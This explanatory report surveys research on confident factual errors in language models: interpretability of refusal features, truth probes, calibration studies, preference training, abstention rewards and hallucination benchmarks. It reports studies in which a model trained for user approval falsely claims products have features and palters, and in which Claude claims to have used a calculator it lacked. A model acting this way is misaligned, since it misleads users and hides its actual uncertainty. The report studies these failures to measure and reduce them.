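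1. Any question in a chat activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model toward a reply such as "I apologize". Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no definite record of such a person.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball".
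4. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, the known-entity features may still suppress the default. Claude then has to produce something, and it produces a plausible guess.

Claude made an error of this last kind when the researchers asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one.

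The researchers also altered the features to test whether they caused these replies. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude said that he played chess. When they suppressed these features during the question about Karpathy, Claude eventually declined to answer. The features therefore help determine whether the model refuses.

This account is incomplete. Some alterations had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity to have an effect, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that analyzing each prompt takes a few hours of human work.

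Javier Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post describes an experiment in Arabic in which the model confidently associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai. Altering the features still worked on this answer, so the mechanism does not seem to depend on whether the stored "fact" is true.

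### Searching for a general signal of truth

Many researchers use a probe, a small program that learns to predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text.

Probes can distinguish true statements from false ones extremely well on easy material. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on 400 statements about capitals, chemical symbols, famous books and planets. Half were false, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Models have learned most of these facts, so the result shows that hidden states differ between true and false statements when the model has the relevant knowledge. It provides little evidence about the questions on which models invent answers.

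*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used probes to predict many of the mistakes models made and, to some extent, the type of mistake. But when the researchers applied a probe trained on one task to another that required a different skill, such as judging the sentiment of a text, it did no better than the model's output probabilities. They concluded that there was probably no universal signal of truth.

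*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (October 2026) reviews evidence that a probe trained on one task transfers to similar tasks, such as from one test of factual recall to another, but fails on very different ones. A model may have several signals, each tied to a particular kind of task.

The signal may also change when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that, for questions about popular subjects, the signal came mainly from the connection between the question and the answer. For obscure subjects, where accuracy was much lower, it came more from patterns in the answer the model had just written. This could make invented answers particularly hard to detect, because a fluent one may have much the same patterns as a correct answer.

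Detecting errors is also harder when models make fewer of them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used one model's hidden states to find claims in another model's text that its source documents did not support. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.763 overall. The score fell to about 0.40 on text from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time.

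A drop of this size can happen without the signal getting worse. Suppose a probe catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of good answers. If half of 1,000 answers contain errors, it raises 350 correct alarms and 100 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.74. If only 100 answers contain errors, it raises 70 correct alarms and 180 false ones, and its F1 is 0.40. As models make fewer errors, users therefore have less reason to act on each alarm from a detector of the same quality.

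### How well models estimate their own performance

A signal inside a model may not affect the confidence the model reports. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared models' token probabilities with their reported confidence on 2,487 questions from an American medical exam. Every model, including GPT-4, typically reported at least 90% confidence, whether its answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities were more informative, because models usually put nearly all the probability on one option when they were right and often spread it over several when they were wrong.

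*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* found a similar problem in four AI systems. GPT-4o, for example, rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 67 of its 71 wrong answers and 165 of its 166 right ones, so a nurse relying on these ratings would have had almost no warning of the wrong answers.

The confidence a model reports may depend partly on the role it is given. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* had three models answer as an expert, as a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. Their reported confidence changed in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same.

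Most of these experiments don't include people, so they don't show whether models are worse than the human alternative. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gave people and chatbots the same five tasks. In two, they predicted football games and Oscar winners. In the other three, they identified sketches, answered trivia questions and guessed facts about an unnamed university. On these, they estimated their scores before and after the main round, without learning which answers were right. The table gives the average results for the sketches and the trivia.

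| Task | Participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

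Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches, then estimated that it had identified more than 14. ChatGPT-4 did as well as people, but its estimate became less accurate after the round, while people's estimates became more accurate.

On the study's trivia questions, both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the round, while people's did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was underconfident both before and after it. The paper's results are more mixed than Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations.

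People were also no better than the models at judging which of their trivia answers were right. Their confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.65 and ChatGPT-4o scored 0.57. Cash and colleagues had written the questions to be hard to look up, and each had only two possible answers, so both people and models were often guessing.

Not all of the later versions improved. On 30 questions about the university, ChatGPT-4o got 16.3 right on average and afterwards estimated that it had got 22.9 right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 19.3 right and estimated 20.3. These models date from early 2025 or earlier.

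*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including the reasoning models o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and answered 79% of the questions correctly. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems but underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern, and it can arise simply because confidence changes less than accuracy when questions get harder.

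Michael and colleagues had models guess the age at which a person would die, which let them vary the difficulty without changing the subject. The models received the person's sex and a minimum age, and estimated the probability that their guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from official American life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of falling within it.

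The reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%. For the other models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, reported about the same confidence however difficult the question was. The reasoning models may have benefited because working through a calculation helps on this task. Writing out steps is less obviously useful for deciding whether one remembers a docket number.

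Forecasting contests provide a limited comparison between AI systems and experts. The platform Metaculus scores the probabilities that forecasters give to future events, so someone who gives 95% to an event that does not happen loses much more than someone who gives it 60%. Professional forecasters clearly outperformed AI systems on Metaculus up to spring 2025, but in 2026 the best systems nearly matched them.

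To do this well in such a contest, a system must give reasonably calibrated probabilities. But every question asks for a probability, and the comparison is with the best systems, not typical chatbots. The result shows what AI systems can do when a task requires an explicit estimate of uncertainty, but not that they express the same uncertainty when a user asks for a date or a citation.

### What training for approval does

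A model might express false confidence because it has no internal signal that it is wrong, or because it has one but was trained to please the user anyway. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes both possibilities. Experiments on preference training, the form of post-training based on people's judgments of answers, help distinguish between them.

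In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. A common formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

In a hypothetical example, people who cannot check the facts choose a confident answer over a hedged one 65% of the time. The confident answer then gets a score about 0.62 higher, whether or not it is true. Developers train the main model to produce high-scoring answers, so confident wording becomes more common. Careful checking would reduce or reverse the advantage for false answers.

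A model can retain useful estimates of its own uncertainty after preference training. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's models seemed poorly calibrated after this training, but that adjusting the temperature largely corrected the problem on several tests. Training therefore seems to have made the probabilities too extreme or too even overall, rather than scrambling the model's estimates, which a single adjustment to all the scores could not have fixed.

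Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure whether preference training makes models more indifferent to truth. Their "Bullshit Index" compares a model's internal belief in a statement, p, with its explicit claim, y, which is 1 if it calls the statement true and 0 if it calls it false. They estimate the belief by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of the reply. The index is

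BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the last two false, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it calls only the first and last true, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it calls only the last two true, r is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01. This last model is lying consistently, and a liar, as Frankfurt observed, pays attention to the truth.

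The index measures whether a model's claims follow its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are correct. A model that repeats a misconception it believes has a low index. The index is undefined for a model that calls every statement true, because a correlation can't be computed when the claims don't vary.

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
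- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, such as mentioning a fund's strong returns but not its high risks.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

The last category is the closest to confident factual error, although an unverified claim may be true. The second shows that a hedge can be evasive. For example, "Studies suggest our product may help" expresses doubt without telling the customer how likely the benefit is.

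In the main experiment, a user in a simulated shop wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant's information about the cheapest product either showed that it had the feature, showed that it did not, or left this unknown. Liang and colleagues tested two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training them to satisfy users immediately. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

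| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature: before | After | Left it uncertain: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Before the training, the model usually acknowledged that it did not know. Afterwards it nearly always claimed that the product had the feature. More than 80% of its responses now received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%.

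The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues found that the model's internal beliefs had changed much less than its claims. They wrote that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. This supports the second explanation of false confidence, that training can break the connection between a signal and what the model tells the user.

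All four kinds of misleading language became more common in the shop, with the largest increases in paltering (57.8%) and unverified claims (55.6%). On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were about 8% to 10%. The estimated loss to a user from a paltering response also nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, while the loss from an unverified claim hardly changed.

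The experiment shows what training for approval can do but exaggerates its usual effect. The models were small and old, the reward was immediate satisfaction, and a sales setting gives an assistant an obvious reason to say yes. In practice, developers also train for accuracy. Many of the false claims contradicted information in the prompt, so they differ from errors of memory about court cases or birthdays. Another AI model classified the responses, and even human judges agreed on the four kinds of language only slightly more than chance would predict.

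Telling a model to reason before answering did not reliably help. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini produced 20.9% more empty rhetoric and 11.5% more paltering. Unverified claims increased by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased for two other models. Models trained to reason, rather than just told to in the prompt, may behave differently, as the test with life expectancies suggests.

### Rewarding models for admitting uncertainty

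Developers can also reward correct answers directly, using a program that checks them. If a model gets no more reward for abstaining than for a wrong answer, this training also encourages guessing. *KARL* (2026) reports that standard training of this kind tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

The simplest correction is to train the model with the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. The size of the penalty determines how sure the model should learn to be before it answers.

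Several experiments have found that such rewards reduce errors. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which rewarding the three outcomes differently reduced hallucinations by 19.1%, though this figure may not be based on the definition of hallucination rate given earlier. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for abstaining on several models and question sets. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

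In its review of earlier methods, *KARL* finds that explicitly training models to abstain reduces hallucinations but still makes them refuse too often and lowers their accuracy. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because some of the doubtful answers a model withholds would have been right.

The loss can be modest, as it was from OpenAI's o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment.

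Newer methods are designed to make models abstain more selectively. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains AI agents that search for information before answering. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The reward for abstaining depends on how often an earlier version of the agent, which could not abstain, answered the same question correctly, and on how the training is progressing. This is meant to stop the agent from abstaining on every difficult question.

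A fixed penalty also builds a single level of caution into the model, although a doctor and someone playing a quiz may want different levels. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a confidence target, so that a user or developer can choose how cautious the answers are. It reports that the models largely kept their general abilities and that their calibration was competitive with other methods.

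These methods depend on the signals that the earlier experiments measured. If a model overestimates its chance of being right, it will keep answering when it should abstain, and a larger penalty may only make it decline more of the questions it can answer. Training may improve the estimate, as it did in experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, but their results suggest that improvement on trivia transfers only partly to other subjects.

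### Implications for the claim of indifference

Hicks and colleagues argue that a model produces true and false statements by the same process and is equally indifferent to the truth of both. The process is the same at the level of tokens, but Anthropic found differences in the model's internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers could trace an intermediate step in which it computed the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

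Anthropic describes the second answer as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The method may have missed a calculation, but the contrast between the answers suggests that this description fits some of a model's answers better than others. If so, an answer is not bullshit merely because a language model wrote it.

The circuit for familiar names is also evidence against a strong version of the claim, that nothing about a model's knowledge affects what it writes. Claude declined to name Batkin's sport because of a signal that is usually a good guide to whether it has the answer. But the signal tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether a particular claim is true. Claude's answer about Karpathy could still be bullshit under Fisher's definition, which depends on whether a system has assessed the content of its statement.

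Liang and colleagues' experiment supports the worry that training a model to please people makes it more indifferent to truth, at least in the sense that its claims no longer follow its internal estimates. But the same model had a lower index before that training, so this kind of indifference is a matter of degree and does not follow just from being a language model. None of these experiments measures intentions, so they cannot refute the claim that ChatGPT does not intend to convey truths.

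Removing indifference would not remove all confident errors either. The model that associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai could report its internal estimate faithfully and still be wrong. If a model's internal estimate is uncertain but it states its answer as fact, developers can change what they reward. Rewarding abstention helps less with a misconception that the model repeats every time, because no internal uncertainty signals when to abstain. In that case, the model needs better information or an outside check.

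## Benchmarks that count wrong answers and refusals

Training experiments show that developers can teach a model to decline questions it is unsure about, though the model then gives fewer right answers. The experiments do not show how far companies have done this with the models they sell, but benchmarks can if they count wrong answers and refusals separately.

The best-known benchmarks of this kind are closed-book tests, in which the model answers short factual questions from memory, without searching the web. HalluHard and the other tests in the next section allow web search.

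### How the questions are written and graded

OpenAI released an early example, SimpleQA, in October 2024. It has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Two people answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only those on which they agreed. Most questions also had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, both OpenAI models. A language model marks each of the tested model's replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

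GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, and declined 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right (29%) but also far fewer wrong (36%), because it declined 35%. The comparison was a little unfair to GPT-4o because OpenAI had chosen the questions partly because GPT-4o failed them. In later tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got 49% of the same questions right and about 44% wrong.

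*AA-Omniscience* followed in November 2025 with 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

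Each model answers each question once. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The main score, called the index in version 1 and the net score in version 1.1, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It ranges from −100 to 100. A guess raises the score on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

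The hallucination rate is less precise than accuracy because it is calculated from only the questions a model did not get right. If a model gets 79% of 3,000 questions right, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 1.5 percentage points. If 57% of its other 630 replies are wrong, the margin of error for that percentage is about 4 points.

### Scores in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark began. Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while those from OpenAI and xAI did well mainly on accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It knew more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was just as likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know.

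The table gives later results. The shares of wrong answers and some of the hallucination rates are calculated from the accuracy figures and scores that Artificial Analysis publishes.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
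| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53% | 4% | 43–64 |

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, has the highest accuracy and the highest score on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions are unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1. But when the model does not know an answer, it is still more likely to give a wrong one than to decline.

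Anthropic's safety filters pass some questions to an older model, so these scores partly reflect that model's answers. For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the benchmark's questions.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behaves very differently, with a hallucination rate of 4.2%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The rate is a share of the questions the model did not get right, not of all factual questions as the article says. Since the model got at least 45% right, it hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of all the questions. Its accuracy was at most about 66%, because anything higher would have put its net score among the top three.

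OpenAI's models improved sharply during the year. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives hallucination rates on version 1 of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so it must have given over 40% fewer wrong answers. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places on version 1.1, so GPT-6.2 Astra's net score is at most 64 and its accuracy at most 77%.

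Reports from mid-2026 gave hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. These rates also measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, at one point the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' rankings, so its 86% rate means it got about 37% of all questions wrong.

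The 48% for Fable 5 is well below the 64% in the table, although both come from version 1. Opus 5 shows a similar difference, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave its rate as 50%. The likely cause is that Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grader in August from a Google model to GPT-5.6 Luna. The company said the change had little effect on its overall ranking but did not discuss hallucination rates. A grader that marks fewer answers as partly correct would raise both accuracy and the hallucination rate, so rates from before and after August are not closely comparable, even for the same questions.

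### Why the hallucination rate can mislead

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5, at 72.6% against 63.6%. The share of all questions it got wrong rose only from about 22% to 24%. Much of the increase in the hallucination rate came from its denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, which shrank because Fable 5.1 got more questions right.

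The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no new errors. On version 1.1, Fable 5.2 got roughly 2,370 questions right and 360 wrong, and declined or partly answered 270. If Anthropic taught it the answers to 100 of the questions it had declined, its wrong answers would stay at 360, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 68%.

This would also lower its score in the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The 100 new right answers would add about 0.33 points for accuracy and subtract about 0.54 for hallucination. The index does give developers a reason to train models to abstain, which Kalai and colleagues found missing from most leaderboards, but here it would penalize an improvement.

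A very low rate is not much use by itself either. In the last rankings Artificial Analysis published for version 1, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is more impressive because the model also gets at least 45% of the questions right.

The accuracy a model loses by declining is harder to determine. The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is at least 13 points, but some or all of it may exist because Carbon knows less. Declining lowers Carbon's accuracy only on questions it would have got right by guessing. If it declined 40% of the questions and one guess in ten would have been right, declining lowered its accuracy by 4 points and prevented wrong answers to 36% of the questions. Measuring this would require a test that also forced the model to guess.

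Declining to answer could have lowered the Claude models' accuracy only slightly, because they rarely declined. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, so guessing on the rest could have added at most 6.6 points. GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate than its predecessor, although it might have scored higher by guessing.

### Whether larger models decline less

In 2024, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published evidence that progress was making models less likely to decline questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* compared older and newer versions of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built. The tasks included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions.

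The larger models, and those with more post-training, gave more right answers, but they also declined much less often, and many of the earlier refusals became wrong answers. The newer models still made mistakes on some easy questions, so a user could not avoid errors by asking only easy ones. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

The 2026 models do not follow one pattern. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Opus 5 and had a higher hallucination rate, much as the 2024 results would suggest. But GPT-6 Astra answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol and had a much lower hallucination rate. The rate for Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 4% for two versions of Gemini 4 a year later. The questions and the grader changed in between, but a drop this large almost certainly reflects a change in the models. This is strong evidence that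 a capable model can decline most of the factual questions it cannot answer.

Larger models tend to know more. Among open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run, Artificial Analysis generally finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy. Whether a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on its size.

### How often wrong answers carry a warning

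*AA-Omniscience* has no separate grade for a hedged answer. If a model replies "probably 1987" and the year is 1988, the answer is wrong but is not a confident factual error by the definition used here. The benchmark's count of wrong answers is therefore an upper limit on the number of confident errors.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the wording directly in five open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods before scoring any answers, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that gives a striking result.

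The researchers took 142 factual questions from existing benchmarks and wrote a second version of each that left out what the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The expected answer stayed the same. Every model answered both versions of each question, giving 1,420 replies.

Two of the researchers scored the replies against the answer key and sorted them by wording into three levels. "Hedged" answers used phrases such as "I think" or "might", and "assertive" ones used words such as "definitely". The middle level, "qualified", covered plain statements and weaker signals of doubt such as "likely".

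Of the wrong answers, 75.3% were not hedged, but only 2.1% were assertive. Nearly all the unhedged ones were in the middle level. That level includes "likely", so the share with no sign of doubt must be somewhat lower than 75.3%, though most errors were still ordinary statements.

The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but a reader who trusted only unhedged answers would still have been misled often. Unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for hedged ones.

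Sadi and colleagues summarize this with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. To see where the figure comes from, pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random and try to identify the wrong one from the wording:

- The chance that only the wrong answer is hedged is 0.247 × 0.889, or about 22%, and the wording points to the right choice.
- The chance that only the right answer is hedged is 0.753 × 0.111, or about 8%, and the wording points to the wrong choice.
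- In the other 70% of pairs, both answers are hedged or neither is, so one can only toss a coin.

The expected success rate is 22% plus half of 70%, or about 57%. Using all three levels of wording instead of two gives the published figure of 0.56.

These results may make the models look worse than they are in normal use. The researchers instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats. They also turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. They tested no proprietary models, so the results don't show how Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would word an error.

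### Questions with something missing

The shortened questions tested whether the models would detect that the user's meaning couldn't be determined. Sadi and colleagues found that the models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of them and answered the rest. All five models had similar results. The wrong-answer columns show the share of attempted answers that were wrong, not the hallucination rate.

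| Model | Asked or declined, shortened question | Wrong, full question | Wrong, shortened question | Wrong answers not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
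| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0% when the context was missing. But the share of all prompts answered wrongly fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models asked for clarification much more often. The share answered correctly fell from 59.9% to 31.8%.

A stronger comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of these, the model was right on the full version and wrong on the shortened one, while the reverse happened in 20.

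The answers rarely warned readers that context was missing. Wrong answers to shortened questions included a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for full questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed. A reply such as "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache" would have let the user correct a wrong assumption.

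On the full questions, the models failed to answer only 12 times out of 710, and nine of those 12 were on faulty questions that referred to answer options the model could not see. They gave about 270 wrong answers, so their hallucination rate was about 96% by the definition used for *AA-Omniscience*. These models could often tell that a question was incomplete, but they almost never declined when they did not know the answer.

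Of the answers the models attempted, 57.4% were wrong on specialist questions and 34.0% on general ones. Many of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out popular misconceptions, so the difference does not show that rare facts caused the errors.

The study also shows how easily a benchmark can miscount refusals. Both scorers had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and because they agreed closely, the usual check on scoring revealed no problem. A later AI-assisted review changed 247 labels to abstentions, and the paper's corrected figures replace those in an earlier version.

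Three further experiments tested whether the user's identity or a worker's occupation affected the replies. The models gave answers about 45% longer to users who described themselves as patients, physicians or researchers than to anonymous users. Users who claimed expertise did not receive fewer safety warnings. When the models used a gendered pronoun for a nurse, they used "she" 117 times out of 118. None of these experiments measured factual errors.

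OpenAI ran a simpler test of missing information when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. It took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and deleted the charts. Its older reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

That is a large improvement, but a model can tell whether a chart is present by checking its input, and it has no similar check for whether it knows an obscure date. GPT-5 usually noticed that a chart was missing, yet it declined only about 7% of the SimpleQA questions.

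### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

All of these rates depend on which questions the researchers chose. OpenAI looked for questions that its own models got wrong, and Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. A benchmark needs hard questions to distinguish between good models, but people also ask chatbots easier ones about capitals, common illnesses and famous films.

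Suppose someone asks Fable 5.2 1,000 everyday questions and it answers 980 correctly. If its hallucination rate on the other 20 is 57%, as it is on the benchmark, it will give about 11 wrong answers. It gives about 120 wrong answers on 1,000 benchmark questions, so the user would see far fewer errors in everyday use even though the hallucination rate is the same.

Even the assumption of a constant hallucination rate may be wrong. A model might recognize that it doesn't know an obscure legal detail but fail to notice a mistake about a familiar subject, as the experiment with Karpathy's papers suggests. Benchmarks of obscure facts could then make it look more cautious than it is. Artificial Analysis found that its published and private questions gave almost the same scores across 86 models. The published questions therefore represent the full benchmark well, but the benchmark may not represent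 what people ask.

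## Tests with search and source documents

A model with a search engine can look up a fact it lacks instead of guessing or declining to answer. Retrieval means fetching documents or search results and giving them to the model to answer from. Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that retrieval would not solve the problem of confident factual errors. Later tests show that search removes most errors on short factual questions but leaves many in detailed answers with citations.

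### Where retrieval can go wrong

Suppose a lawyer asks a model with web search the question Schwartz was researching in the Avianca case, whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for an injured passenger to sue. The answer can go wrong at five points:

1. Deciding whether to search. The model may answer from memory and invent a case like *Varghese*. GPT-4 often failed to call its plug-ins in Davis and Aaronson's test.
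2. Writing the query. If the query doesn't mention that the flight was international, the results may concern a different time limit. GPT-4's 40 failed queries about the Hundred Years' War were errors at this step.
3. Choosing a source. The results may include news stories that quote the fake *Varghese* opinion, and the model could mistake the quotation for law.
4. Reading the source. A real decision may set out the passenger's argument before rejecting it, and the model may report the argument as the ruling.
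5. Citing the source. The model may state a rule it remembers and attach a real decision that says nothing about it, as the fake opinion did with *Begier v. I.R.S.*

A model can recover from some of these errors, for example by rewording a query that returned nothing useful. But an error at any of the last three steps can come with a link to a real page, which makes the answer look checked.

### Short questions with answers on the web

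Search helps most when a web page states the answer outright, as is often the case for SimpleQA questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o built for searching answered 90% of these questions correctly, and GPT-5 Thinking with web search answered 95.1%. Without search, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and GPT-5 answered 49%.

GPT-5 Thinking therefore got at most 4.9% of the questions wrong with search. Some of those answers may not have been errors, since OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. The versions tested with and without search also differed in other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps of about 50 points.

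Search also helps on Google's FACTS benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Hacks/Hackers cautions that Google's own model leads the ranking and that newsroom work is messier than a benchmark.

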